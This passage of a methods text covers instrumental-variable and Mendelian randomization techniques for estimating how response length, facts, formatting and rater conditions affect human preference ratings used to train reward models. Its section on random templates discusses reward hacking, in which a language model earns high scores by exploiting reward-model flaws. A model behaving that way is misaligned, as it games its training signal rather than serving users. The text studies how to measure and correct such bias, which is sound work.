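For single responses, a developer can check much of this by running the model. Generating 100 answers to each prompt with the instruction and 100 without it shows whether the share of long answers falls for any prompt. If it never falls, and exclusion holds for each prompt, the ratio is an average of the effects for the individual prompts, weighted by how much the instruction raises each prompt's share of long answers.

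The weights can matter a great deal. In another constructed example, half of the prompts ask for explanations and half ask for simple facts:

| Kind of prompt | Long answers without the instruction | Long answers with it | Effect of length on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 40% | 95% | +0.50 |
| Simple fact | 20% | 45% | −0.14 |

The instrument gives (0.55 × 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.14)/(0.55 + 0.25) = 0.30. A plain average over all prompts is 0.18, and applying the 0.30 to simple questions would get the sign wrong. Comparing discordant pairs of fresh draws uses a third set of weights, so the two methods can disagree even if both are correct.

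### System versions as instruments

Companies that test new versions of a system on random groups of users already have many instruments. Hartford and colleagues used such tests to measure how an ad's position on the Bing search page affects clicks. Position is confounded with what the user wants. For example, someone who searches for "Coke" is likely to click on Coca-Cola's ad, which is also likely to be at the top. Bing had run experiments that randomly assigned pairs of advertiser and search query to different scoring algorithms, so the same ad appeared in different positions for reasons unrelated to the user. Hartford and colleagues gave their network the experiment's identity as the instrument, along with the text of the query and the web address. Taddy (2016), one of the researchers, says the data included about 100 background tests.

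On more than 20 million observations, a naive regression estimated that moving from first to second position reduces the click rate by 70%, while the estimate with the instrument was 12%. Nobody knows the true figure, but the network reproduced the broad findings of an earlier study that had built its instruments by hand. For example, position mattered much less when people had typed the advertiser's own web address into the search box.

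Exclusion is fairly plausible for ads because the scoring algorithm changes where an ad appears but not its wording. Most ranking experiments change the predictions of what users will find relevant, so Friedberg and colleagues chose one that changed only the bidding. A new version of a chatbot, by contrast, changes the wording of the answers, and developers usually release it because they expect better answers.

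Suppose that version A writes long answers 80% of the time and version B 20% of the time. Length has no effect on ratings, but A is also more accurate, which adds 0.5 to its ratings at any length. Using the version as an instrument for length then gives an estimated length effect of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, all of which comes from the difference in accuracy.

Athey and colleagues suggest using their within-pair method to compare two models whose answers or conversations are too long for people to judge side by side. The method also helps here. Both models answer each prompt, and the user rates one of the answers, chosen at random. If A and B write their answers independently, 64% of prompts get a long answer from A and a short one from B, and 4% get the reverse. Pooling these pairs still gives a false effect of length of about 0.44, because nearly all the long answers come from A. But estimating the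 effect separately for each kind of pair gives +0.5 and −0.5, and their unweighted average is the correct answer, zero. This requires A's advantage to be the same at every length, and enough of the rare pairs in which B wrote the long answer.

Raters may also react to a model's name. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes an experiment that largely prevents this by labeling four models only as A to D. 117 people gave 1,392 ratings to the models' texts in three contexts, with the texts shown in random order. But each label referred to the same model throughout a participant's session, so someone who liked Model A's first text may have favored its later ones. Participants in the same condition also saw the same pre-generated texts. Because there was only one text per model and context, it is hard to separate a model's general style from the peculiarities of a dozen texts, however many people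 rate them.

### Features that readers perceive

An instrument can also connect what a text contains with what readers notice in it. Imai and Nakamura study texts such as biographies of political candidates, which voters rate from 0 to 100. Coders can establish whether a biography mentions military service, but readers may disagree about what counts as a military background. A reader's attitudes may influence both what they notice and the rating they give. Imai and Nakamura therefore use the coded feature as an instrument for the perceived one.

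The same ratio gives the effect of perceived confidence on ratings. In a constructed example, 80% of readers find a response confident if it has assertive wording and 20% if it does not, a difference of 0.60. Assertive responses get ratings 0.15 higher, after adjustment for the rest of the text. The effect of perceived confidence is then 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. This effect applies to readers who find the response confident with the assertive wording but not without it.

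The adjustment is necessary because randomly assigning texts to readers does not randomize which texts contain the feature. Biographies that mention military service also differ from other biographies in length, education and family details. Imai and Nakamura have an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word, and they record the model's internal representation of each text. A neural network then condenses this representation into a summary of the other features that influence perception and ratings.

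The method rests on three main assumptions:

- **Separability:** it is possible to change the coded feature without changing the others. One can turn "He is a lawyer" into "She is a lawyer" and leave the occupation alone. But changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" also changes the pronoun, so the effect of the title is not separable from that of the pronoun.
- **Monotonicity:** the coded feature never makes a reader less likely to perceive it.
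- **Exclusion:** with the other features held constant, the coded feature affects the rating only if the reader perceives it.

Imai and Nakamura consider monotonicity reasonable in many settings, but they doubt that exclusion holds, because a feature may influence readers who don't notice it. If this influence accounts for 0.06 of the 0.15 in the example, the effect of perceived confidence is 0.09/0.60 = 0.15 instead of 0.25.

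Readers' perceptions are also hard to measure because the order of the questions can affect the answers. Asking readers whether a response sounds confident before they rate it draws their attention to confidence. Asking afterwards avoids this, but a high rating may lead them to describe the response as more confident.

### Can random templates prevent reward hacking?

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Ernest Fokoué proposes an instrument against reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The aim is to estimate how the true quality of a response affects human preference, without the influence of surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. The proposed instrument is a randomly assigned response template that constrains "format independently of content". With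 Z for the template, D for the response and Y for the true preference, the estimate is

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D),

which for two templates is the ratio from the encouragement design. Fokoué requires that the template affect preference only through the quality of the response and not through surface features.

A template that changes only the format, as described, cannot meet this requirement. It doesn't shift the quality of the content, so the denominator is zero, and any effect it has on ratings must come through the format, which exclusion rules out. In practice a template will probably change the content a little, which makes it a weak instrument that also violates exclusion. Suppose a template with headings improves content by 0.05 points, each point of content raises the rating by one point, and readers like the headings themselves enough to add another 0.20 to the rating. The estimated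 effect of content is then (0.05 + 0.20)/0.05 = 5, when the true effect is 1.

The accompanying causal diagram has no arrow from the response to the true preference, so under that diagram the effect to be estimated would be zero. The paper's simulation of reward hacking does not test the proposal, because it uses no templates and relies on double machine learning, which adjusts for measured confounders.

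Random templates are more useful for testing whether format itself causes judged quality. The template is then an instrument for format, and exclusion requires that it not change the content. A script that adds headings and bullet points to finished answers meets this requirement almost by construction. Every answer also gets the format it was assigned, so the difference in ratings is the effect of format, with no need to divide by the template's effect on format.

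If the language model writes its answers to fit the template, the content may change too. Wu and colleagues note that exclusion cannot be tested directly, but a developer can look for this violation by removing all headings, bullets and bold text and having new raters judge the plain versions. Suppose the template raises ratings by 0.20 with the formatting and by 0.12 without it. The model must then have written different content for the template, and if the two effects add up, only 0.08 comes from the format. A difference of zero between the plain versions would be less conclusive, because text written to go under headings may read badly without them, which could hide an improvement in the content.

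## Detecting and correcting instruments that change several features at once

A script can remove the headings from a finished answer, but it can't easily remove the extra facts that came with a request for more length. With a single instruction, a developer can't tell how much of the change in ratings comes from such side effects. Using several instructions that lengthen answers by different amounts can help, because side effects may leave a pattern in the ratings. Epidemiologists often have dozens of genetic variants for one biomarker and have developed methods that use such patterns to detect pleiotropy and sometimes correct for it. We can apply these methods to text by treating each instruction, or each past experiment on the system, as one variant.

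### Pooling several instructions

Let x_j be the change in average length that instruction j causes, and y_j the change in the average rating. If β is the effect of length and d_j is the instruction's direct effect, meaning its effect on ratings by every route except length, then

y_j = βx_j + d_j,

and the usual ratio is

b_j = y_j / x_j = β + d_j / x_j.

Exclusion means that every d_j is zero. Yao and colleagues explain that without this assumption, four instructions give four equations but five unknowns (β and the four direct effects). More ratings don't help, and neither do more instructions, because each one adds an unknown along with its equation. Every method for dealing with pleiotropy therefore has to replace exclusion with some other assumption about the direct effects.

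The standard way to combine the ratios is inverse-variance weighting. With s_j as the standard error of y_j, the pooled estimate is

b_pooled = Σ(x_j y_j / s_j²) / Σ(x_j² / s_j²).

This is a weighted average of the ratios that gives the most weight to instructions that change length a lot. On a graph of y against x, it is the slope of the best line through the origin. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, note that this estimate equals the two-stage least squares estimate in large samples. It is correct if all the direct effects are zero, or if they happen to cancel out.

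In a constructed example, four instructions lengthen answers by 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Each extra hundred words truly raises the average rating by 0.1 points. Each instruction also makes the answers more careful, which adds 0.3 points to the average rating regardless of length.

| Added words (hundreds) | Gain from length | Direct effect | Total gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
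| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.175 |

If the four gains have equal standard errors, the pooled estimate is 6.0/30 = 0.20, twice the true effect.

The ratios in the last column disagree, which is a warning sign. Cochran's Q measures the disagreement:

Q = Σ (x_j² / s_j²)(b_j − b_pooled)².

If all the instructions are valid and length has the same effect for each of them, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are instructions. With four instructions, it exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. In the example, Q equals 0.06/s², where s is the standard error of each gain, so Q is 6 when s is 0.1 and 24 when s is 0.05. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each instruction has its own control group, a standard error of 0.1 requires 6,400 ratings in total and a standard error of 0.05 requires 25,600.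 With 6,400 ratings, the test would miss the problem about half the time.

A high Q doesn't prove pleiotropy. Tsao and colleagues showed that ratios also differ when instructions add different mixes of facts and padding. Before interpreting Q, the developer has to decide whether to estimate the bundled or the isolated effect, because the added facts count as a direct effect only when estimating the isolated one.

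### Egger regression

Bowden and colleagues noticed a resemblance between pleiotropy and publication bias. When journals reject small studies that find nothing, the small studies that do appear report larger effects than the big ones. In the table, the weakest instruction likewise has the largest ratio, because dividing the same 0.3 by a smaller change in length produces a larger error. Medical researchers test for publication bias with Egger regression, and Bowden and colleagues adapted it to genetic variants. Instead of forcing the line through the origin, they estimate an intercept c as well:

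y_j = c + βx_j.

In the example, the line through the four gains has a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of 0.3. The regression recovers both the true effect of length and the direct effect, even though none of the four instructions satisfies exclusion.

This works only if the direct effects are unrelated to how strongly the instruments shift the feature. Epidemiologists call this the InSIDE assumption, for "instrument strength independent of direct effect". With equal standard errors, the slope equals

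β + Cov(d, x) / Var(x),

so any covariance between the direct effects and the changes in length goes straight into the estimate. With only a few instructions, some covariance will arise by chance, and the method is therefore meant for large numbers of instruments. Under InSIDE, the intercept estimates the average direct effect. An intercept other than zero is a warning even without that assumption, because valid instruments would produce a line through the origin.

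Egger regression is much less precise than pooling. In the example, its standard error is about 2.4 times as large, so it needs about six times as many ratings to be as precise. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, explain that precision depends on how much the instruments differ in strength. If all four instructions added about 250 words, the data would contain almost no information about the slope of the line. But one instruction that is much stronger than the rest can reverse the sign of the slope on its own. Burgess and Thompson recommend repeating the analysis with each instrument left out in turn.

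Burgess and Thompson define every variant so that it raises the risk factor. For text, this means using the effect of removing "Be brief", which lengthens answers. Suppose that "Be brief" shortens answers by 200 words but also makes the model more careful, like the other instructions. The shorter length lowers ratings by 0.2 and the added care raises them by 0.3, so the instruction raises ratings by 0.1 and removing it lowers them by 0.1. The reversal also changes its direct effect from +0.3 to −0.3, so its point lies far below the line through the other four. It is safer to analyze requests for longer and shorter answers separately.

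A shared control group can also create a false intercept. If the developer compares all four instructions with the same control conversations, and those happen to get ratings 0.1 too low, every gain will be 0.1 too high, which looks exactly like a constant direct effect. The developer can avoid this by using separate control groups or by accounting for the shared error in the calculation.

Bowden and colleagues applied Egger regression to blood pressure and coronary artery disease, using 29 genetic variants. Pooling the variants' estimates gave an odds ratio of 1.055 per mmHg of systolic pressure (P = 4 × 10⁻⁶), while Egger regression gave 1.015, which was compatible with no effect (P = 0.64). Drug trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart disease, and the Egger interval was wide enough to include the effect they found. The Egger result is therefore better read as a loss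 of precision than as evidence against a causal effect.

They also suggest that the pattern in these data might not be due to pleiotropy. Researchers had chosen the variants because they looked strong in the same data, which exaggerates the strength of the weaker ones. A developer who tries 100 wordings and keeps those that produced the longest answers would have the same problem, but could easily solve it by generating new answers with those wordings and measuring their length. Using separate answers to measure length also helps with a problem raised in Bowden (2017). *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* advises against the standard version of the method when the same people supply both the exposure and the outcome data.

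### Medians and modes

Other methods assume that some instruments are valid but don't require the analyst to know which. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2016) proposes the weighted median. The analyst sorts the ratios, gives each the weight x_j²/s_j², and takes the value at which half the total weight lies on either side. If more than half of the weight comes from valid instruments, this value approaches the true effect as the data grow, however bad the other instruments are. For example, if five equally strong instructions have ratios of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, the median is 0.10 and the mean is 0.19.

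The mode-based estimate requires even less. Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, assume only that the valid instruments form the largest group with the same ratio. Suppose that seven equally strong instructions have ratios of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40. Most of them are invalid and the median is 0.18, but the most common value is still 0.10. Ratios from real data are never exactly equal, so the method draws a small bell curve around each one, adds the curves up and finds the peak of

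f(x) = Σ w_j exp(−½((x − b_j)/h)²),

where w_j is the weight of instrument j and h is the width of the curves. A larger h makes the estimate more stable but increases the influence of invalid instruments.

Hartwig and colleagues tested this in simulations with 30 variants and no true effect. When 60% of the variants were invalid, the average estimate was 0.47 with pooling, 0.31 with the weighted median and 0.13 with the weighted mode. Egger regression came closest to zero, at 0.01, but its standard error was 0.23. The simulation's conditions suited both Egger regression and the mode, because the direct effects were random, unrelated to the variants' strength and different from one variant to another.

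*A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data* (Slob and Burgess, 2020) compared nine methods in another simulation. The contamination mixture method, which also relies on valid instruments forming the largest group, had the smallest average squared error.

Bowden and colleagues also analyzed real data on the two kinds of cholesterol. The table shows their estimates of the change in the log odds of coronary artery disease per standard deviation of each kind, with standard errors in parentheses. For each kind, they used every variant clearly associated with it, including variants that also affect other blood fats.

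| Method | LDL | HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.48 (0.06) | −0.25 (0.07) |
| Simple median | 0.43 (0.07) | −0.27 (0.09) |
| Weighted median | 0.46 (0.07) | −0.07 (0.07) |
| Egger regression | 0.62 (0.10) | −0.01 (0.12) |

All four methods indicate that LDL is harmful. For HDL, the weighted median and Egger regression remove most of the apparent protection, consistent with Voight and colleagues' 2012 result. But Thomas and colleagues later found conflicting results for different genes, which suggests that an estimate near zero may be an average of opposite effects. Each method estimates a single β, so their agreement doesn't show that a single β exists.

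### When every check passes on a wrong answer

In a variant of the example with four instructions, length still adds 0.1 per hundred words, but the direct effect is also 0.1 per hundred words instead of a constant 0.3. The rating gains become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so every ratio is 0.20. The pooled estimate, the median, the mode and the Egger slope are all 0.20, and both Q and the intercept are zero. A developer who ran every test would find perfect agreement, even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

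A constant direct effect is possible for text, for instance if any request for a detailed answer makes the model check its work. But proportional direct effects seem more likely, because a language model usually makes an answer longer by adding content. Suppose the instructions make the model cover the question more thoroughly, and each step in thoroughness adds 100 words and half a fact, so a stronger request increases both. If a fact is worth 0.2 points, the facts add 0.1 points per hundred words, as in the example.

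Burgess and Thompson make the same argument about genes. If a variant affects the outcome through a confounder, a larger effect on the confounder makes the instrument stronger and the direct effect larger. They find it hard to imagine how InSIDE could hold when several variants act through confounders. Here the confounder is thoroughness, which influences both length and judged quality.

The median and the mode are not much safer, because the median needs the invalid instruments to be in a minority and the mode needs them to disagree with one another. All the instructions go through the same language model, which learned what a longer answer looks like from the same texts. If four of the seven instructions in the earlier example add facts in the same proportion and have a ratio of 0.30, both the median and the mode are 0.30. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*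 (2023) notes that robust methods work better when problems affect some genetic variants sporadically than when they affect all variants systematically, and a language model's habits are systematic.

The 2016 simulations by Bowden and colleagues show how far estimates can be from the true effect. The table gives the average estimates with 25 variants, of which 30% on average were invalid, and data on 20,000 people. The true effect was zero in every case.

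| Direct effects | Inverse-variance weighting | Weighted median | Egger regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to instrument strength | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Through a confounder, so related to strength | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Egger regression is nearly unbiased in the first row and the worst of the three in the second. In the original paper on the method, it was less biased than pooling even when InSIDE failed, so its advantage over pooling depends on how InSIDE fails. The data can't show which row applies because, as Yao and colleagues point out, neither InSIDE nor the assumptions behind the median and mode can be tested.

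The 0.20 in the example is still correct as the bundled effect of 100 more words and the facts these instructions add with them, but not as the isolated effect of the added length.

Text has one advantage over genes here, because the developer can count the facts. If every instruction adds about half a fact per hundred words, InSIDE is false for the part of the direct effect that comes from facts. To correct for this, the developer can include the number of facts in the model and find an instruction that changes the ratio of facts to words.

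### Two features, two instructions

In another constructed example, a developer tests two instructions. "Be wordier" adds 300 words and no facts, and ratings stay the same. "Add facts" adds 200 words and 4 facts, and ratings rise by 0.8. If we used only the second instruction and considered only length, we would estimate that each extra hundred words raises ratings by 0.8/2 = 0.4.

Instead, let β_L be the effect of a hundred words with the facts held fixed, and β_F the effect of one fact with the length held fixed. The two instructions give two equations:

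3β_L + 0β_F = 0

2β_L + 4β_F = 0.8.

The first gives β_L = 0, and the second then gives β_F = 0.2. Length has no effect, and each fact adds 0.2 points.

Epidemiologists call this multivariable Mendelian randomization. With more than two instruments, they fit

y_j = β₁x₁_j + β₂x₂_j + error

by weighted regression without an intercept. Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues (2018), in *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization*, explain that the analysis needs at least as many instruments as features. An instrument may affect both features, but it must not affect the outcome by any route outside them. Instruments that affect only one of the features are worth keeping, since dropping them makes the estimates less precise.

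The instructions must also change the features in different proportions. Suppose that "Be wordier" had added 6 facts along with its 3 hundred words, and that ratings had risen by 1.2. The equations would then be

3β_L + 6β_F = 1.2

2β_L + 4β_F = 0.8,

which both reduce to β_L + 2β_F = 0.4. Facts might be worth 0.2 each and length nothing, or length might be worth 0.4 per hundred words and facts nothing, and no number of ratings could decide between the two. This is the earlier case in which every check passed. Any number of instructions that add facts and words in the same proportion count as only one instruction for this purpose.

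Estimates are very noisy when two instructions change facts and length in similar but not identical proportions. If "Be wordier" added 5 facts instead of none, the equations would have a unique solution, but the standard error of β_L would be nearly ten times as large as in the original example. Each instruction might still look like a strong instrument for length on its own. *Testing and correcting for weak and pleiotropic instruments* (Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden, 2021) develops a conditional F-statistic that can detect this problem by measuring how well the instruments predict each feature given the others. A developer can calculate it from generated answers before paying for any ratings, and can look for better wordings if the value is low. "Be wordier" can add some facts, as long as its ratio of facts to words is clearly different from that of "Add facts".

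Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution if the proportions differ, so the example can't test exclusion. Adding a third instruction would make a test possible. If "Give examples" added 250 words and 2 facts, the estimates would predict a gain of 0.4. If the actual gain, measured precisely, were 0.7, then either something other than words and facts raised the ratings, or the two effects don't simply add up, as in the earlier sky example.

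The multivariable method uses only the changes in the number of facts that the instructions cause, so it preserves the randomization, unlike a regression that controls for each answer's number of facts. Sanderson and colleagues found in simulations that the method remained unbiased even when the outcome influenced the second exposure, in which case controlling directly for that exposure creates bias.

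The direct effect of length also differs from its total effect. If writing a longer answer leads the language model to include more facts, the total effect includes the value of those facts, but the multivariable estimate leaves it out. With facts in the statistical model, β_L is therefore close to the isolated effect of length, although tone, structure and accuracy may still change along with length. Each of these can be added to the statistical model too, but each requires another instruction that shifts it in a different proportion relative to the other features.

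### Hundreds of past experiments

Companies that constantly test changes to their products may already have enough instruments to separate the effects of features that change together. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, give the example of a video service that wants to know how watching funny or serious videos affects users' satisfaction. An experiment that increases views of funny videos will probably change views of serious and short ones too. Peysakhovich and Eckles call this a "fat hand" intervention because it changes several causes at once. A large collection of these experiments might separate the effects, even though no single experiment can.

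The method starts by treating membership in each test group as an instrument. If the groups are equally large, two-stage least squares is equivalent to regressing the groups' average outcomes on their average features. The company needs only these averages, which its testing system already stores, so it doesn't have to describe what each experiment changed. The same method would work for a chatbot, with average length, number of facts and number of headings as the features and the average rating as the outcome.

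Most product tests change very little, which makes them weak instruments. Peysakhovich and Eckles prove that the resulting bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users. To address this bias, they calculate how likely each group's average features would be if the experiment had changed nothing. If that probability is not low enough, they set the group's features to zero so that the group has no influence on the estimate.

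Suppose that the effects on average length have a standard deviation of 5 words across 90 weak experiments and 50 words across 10 strong ones. Chance differences between the groups' users and questions add confounded variation with a standard deviation of 10 words. About 27% of the variance in length is then confounded across all 100 experiments, compared with 4% across the 10 strong ones. Using only the strong experiments therefore removes most of the bias but makes the estimate noisier. In practice, the analyst has to use the averages to infer which experiments are strong.

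The analyst sets the threshold for discarding experiments using a form of cross-validation. The analyst splits the users in each test group into two halves, fits the model on the first half, and uses the first half's features to predict the second half's outcomes. Both halves received the same treatment but contain different people, so a relationship that comes only from the people in the first half won't help the prediction. Ordinary cross-validation predicts people's outcomes from their own features, so it favors confounded relationships, and in simulations it led to almost no regularization.

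The researchers tested the method using 798 test groups from experiments at Facebook and seven performance indicators. The experiments supplied realistic changes in the indicators, but the researchers chose the causal effects so that they would know the right answer. Two-stage least squares reduced the squared error of a naive regression by more than 70%. Discarding weak experiments reduced the error further, bringing it close to that of an ideal estimator that uses each experiment's true effect on the indicators. A Bayesian alternative reduced the bias but was much noisier.

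In the simulation, the experiments affected outcomes only through the seven indicators, so the study shows that the method handles weak instruments well but doesn't test what happens when exclusion fails. In the example with four instructions, keeping only the strongest one would improve the estimate slightly, from 0.20 to 0.175, if the direct effect is constant, and wouldn't change it if the direct effect is proportional to length. A chatbot company would have to list every feature that its experiments change and that raters care about.

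The experiments would also have to change those features independently. The Facebook experiments had correlated effects on the indicators, but enough independent variation to separate them. With very few test groups, however, even the ideal estimator sometimes did worse than two-stage least squares, because the indicators moved almost in parallel. Even a large number of past chatbot tests may have this problem if nearly all of them made answers both longer and more informative.

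### Mass-produced studies

The ease of running these analyses has damaged Mendelian randomization. In *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) counted about 16,000 papers that mention the method in their title or abstract. They inspected roughly a hundred of the most recent and found signs of low quality in the large majority, such as clear errors in method or little reason to study the two variables together. The group, which includes pioneers of the method and its software, reports that free databases and automated tools let anyone run an analysis in minutes, companies sell finished papers to researchers who need publications, and language models can now help write entire papers. Searches per user in one large database have also increased massively, which suggests to them that some people keep trying pairs of variables until they find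 a significant result.

Journals have responded with stricter screening. PLOS One received nearly 1,800 Mendelian randomization manuscripts in 2024, according to Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025) in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*. Its staff now reject submissions that lack a completed reporting checklist, a justified question, or confirmation in an independent dataset. However, *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (2024) warns that a technically flawless paper can still be meaningless, for instance if its question or choice of variants is inappropriate.

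New statistical methods can also spread before anyone has tested them properly. Hemani and colleagues describe studies using non-linear Mendelian randomization that appeared in leading journals and influenced clinical guidelines before other researchers found serious flaws in the method. The journals later retracted the studies.

Tests of response features could go wrong in the same way, and probably faster. A developer can generate hundreds of instructions, measure dozens of features automatically and apply every estimator in this section to each feature. If 20 features have no effect on ratings and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Choosing among five estimators after seeing the results raises that chance further. A developer can prevent this by choosing the feature, the instructions and the main estimator before collecting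 ratings, and by repeating any positive finding with new prompts and new raters.

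## Raters, selective feedback and variation that is not random

Choosing the analysis in advance doesn't help if the variation it relies on isn't random. In the methods so far, the developer created the random variation by sampling responses or assigning instructions. In much preference data, users chose their own prompts, vendors chose the raters, and many responses never got a rating. Each of these can make long and short responses differ in ways other than length.

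### Users who choose their own prompts

Without randomization, causal estimates usually rest on three assumptions. Each recorded rating must be the rating that person would give that response, regardless of what other people saw. After adjustment for measured differences, the people and prompts that get long responses must be comparable to those that get short ones. Every kind of person and prompt must also have some chance of getting either length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* contrasts the assumptions needed for reliable generalization with how developers usually collect data. One problem it identifies is the confounding by users' objectives mentioned earlier.

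In a constructed example, students ask 90% of the questions about concepts and programmers ask 90% of the questions about code. Students prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time and programmers 30% of the time, whatever the question. The longer answer therefore wins 75% of comparisons on concepts and 35% on code. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor longer answers to questions about concepts and shorter answers to questions about code, although the type of question has no effect on anyone's preference. When a programmer asked about a concept, the model would favor the longer answer, which programmers reject 70% of the time.

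Sampling both answers at random doesn't prevent this mistake. It gives the right effect of length for the people who asked each type of question, but doesn't explain why the effects differ. If equal numbers of students and programmers judged randomly assigned questions, the longer answer would win 55% of the time for both types. The paper advocates targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data, and assigning prompts at random is one such intervention. But people may judge answers to someone else's question differently from answers to their own.

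A simple balance check is to count how many raters of each kind judged each type of prompt. If no programmer asked about a concept, the data contain no information about what programmers want from answers to such questions.

### Random and non-random raters

Economists often use the random assignment of judges to court cases as an instrument to estimate the effects of longer sentences, because strict judges impose longer ones. Randomly assigned raters can't serve as the same kind of instrument for response length, because a rater supplies the outcome rather than the treatment. A strict rater gives a response a lower rating without changing its length. The instrument's effect on length is therefore zero, and the usual ratio, which divides by that effect, is undefined. Random assignment does let a researcher measure how strict each rater is, and it prevents strict raters from getting more of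 the long responses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset without such assignment. One vendor supplied the raters for general, science and coding tasks, and another for multilingual tasks. Raters of the multilingual tasks more often judged one response only slightly better than the other, and the responses they compared were shorter, averaging 1,157 characters against 1,734 in the general tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The data can't separate these explanations because neither vendor rated the other's tasks. An analyst who pooled the two sets of tasks would find stronger preferences among longer responses, possibly for reasons unrelated to length. Sending both vendors the same random sample of prompts would show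 how much their raters differ.

The same rater may also judge differently from one hour to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work shifts what raters reward. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without data, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation. In their model, the probability that A beats B is an average over the states s that raters may be in,

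P(A beats B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

Independent ups and downs tend to average out over many labels. A shift in one direction does not, even if every rater works separately.

A shift like this would confound a test of length if long responses tended to appear late in the day, when raters were tired and strict. Randomizing the order of tasks prevents that. If tired raters also care less about length, the randomized estimate is still valid, but it applies to the project's particular mix of tired and rested raters. Analysts can check the balance by comparing the average length of responses across raters and times of day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the rater IDs and task-routing logs needed for this are often missing.

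### Display order

Swapping the display order of two responses doesn't change the length of either, so display order can't be an instrument for length. It can still change the rater's judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists presentation order among the influences on people's choices that a model should not learn.

Measuring how response order affects raters' preferences requires randomizing the order. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers cannot tell whether raters favored the response they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. If the order were random, stronger models would have written more of the second responses only by chance.

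In the newer dataset, raters slightly favored the first response on coding tasks. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), their average preference on these tasks was −0.128. With 8,857 coding tasks and a standard deviation of 1.92, the standard error is 0.02, so chance can't explain this result. The average was slightly positive for the other three types of task, so the differences canceled out and the overall average was −0.003. Analysts should therefore check for position effects within each type of task.

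Order can matter more when people see responses one after another. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers rated each response on its own, then compared it with the previous one. They preferred the current response in 70% of annotations.

Suppose that length has no effect, but the longer response comes second in 70% of pairs. If the second response wins 53% of the time, about its share in HelpSteer2-Preference when ties are excluded, the longer one wins 51% of the time. If the second response wins 70% of the time, the longer one wins 58%. If the order is random, the longer response wins 50% of the time in both cases, and the second response's share of wins measures the position effect.

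### When only some people give feedback

Developers can also use feedback from ordinary users, but most users give none. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions and comes disproportionately from dissatisfied people. They cite a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from this feedback and 83% after correction.

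This selection can bias a comparison even when chance decides who gets a long answer. In a constructed example, length has no effect on satisfaction, but satisfied readers of long answers are more likely to click the thumbs-up button:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 800 | 800 |
| Share of satisfied users who vote | 4% | 2% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who vote | 10% | 10% |
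| Votes up and down | 32 and 20 | 16 and 20 |
| Positive share of votes | 62% | 44% |
| Answers without a vote | 94.8% | 96.4% |

The 17-point difference comes entirely from who votes. The last row is a warning sign, because if random assignment changes how many readers vote, it has probably also changed which kinds of readers vote. Equal shares of readers voting would not rule out the problem, however. If 3% of satisfied and 6% of dissatisfied readers of long answers voted, each length would get 36 votes, but 67% of the votes on long answers would be positive.

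The share of answers without votes also limits what one can conclude without further assumptions. If 5% of answers in each group have no vote, the difference in satisfaction between the groups could fall anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide. If 95% have none, that range is 190 points wide, out of a possible 200.

Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (2026), train reward models on feedback from ordinary users, who tend to rate the responses they feel strongly about. To correct for this, the method weights each rating by the inverse of the estimated probability that the user would give one. (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also calls its method CausalRM, but that method separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model.)

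Such weights would solve the problem in the table if the analyst knew all the voting rates. For long answers, the 32 positive votes would count 25 times each and the 20 negative ones 10 times each, which gives the correct positive share of 80%. But the analyst can't work out separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users from the votes. An analyst who only knew that 5.2% of users voted on long answers would give every vote on them the same weight, and the positive share would remain 62%.

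Clicks and copied text are even harder to interpret, because people seldom copy an answer to show that they dislike it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed signal as

Y = Y* × T,

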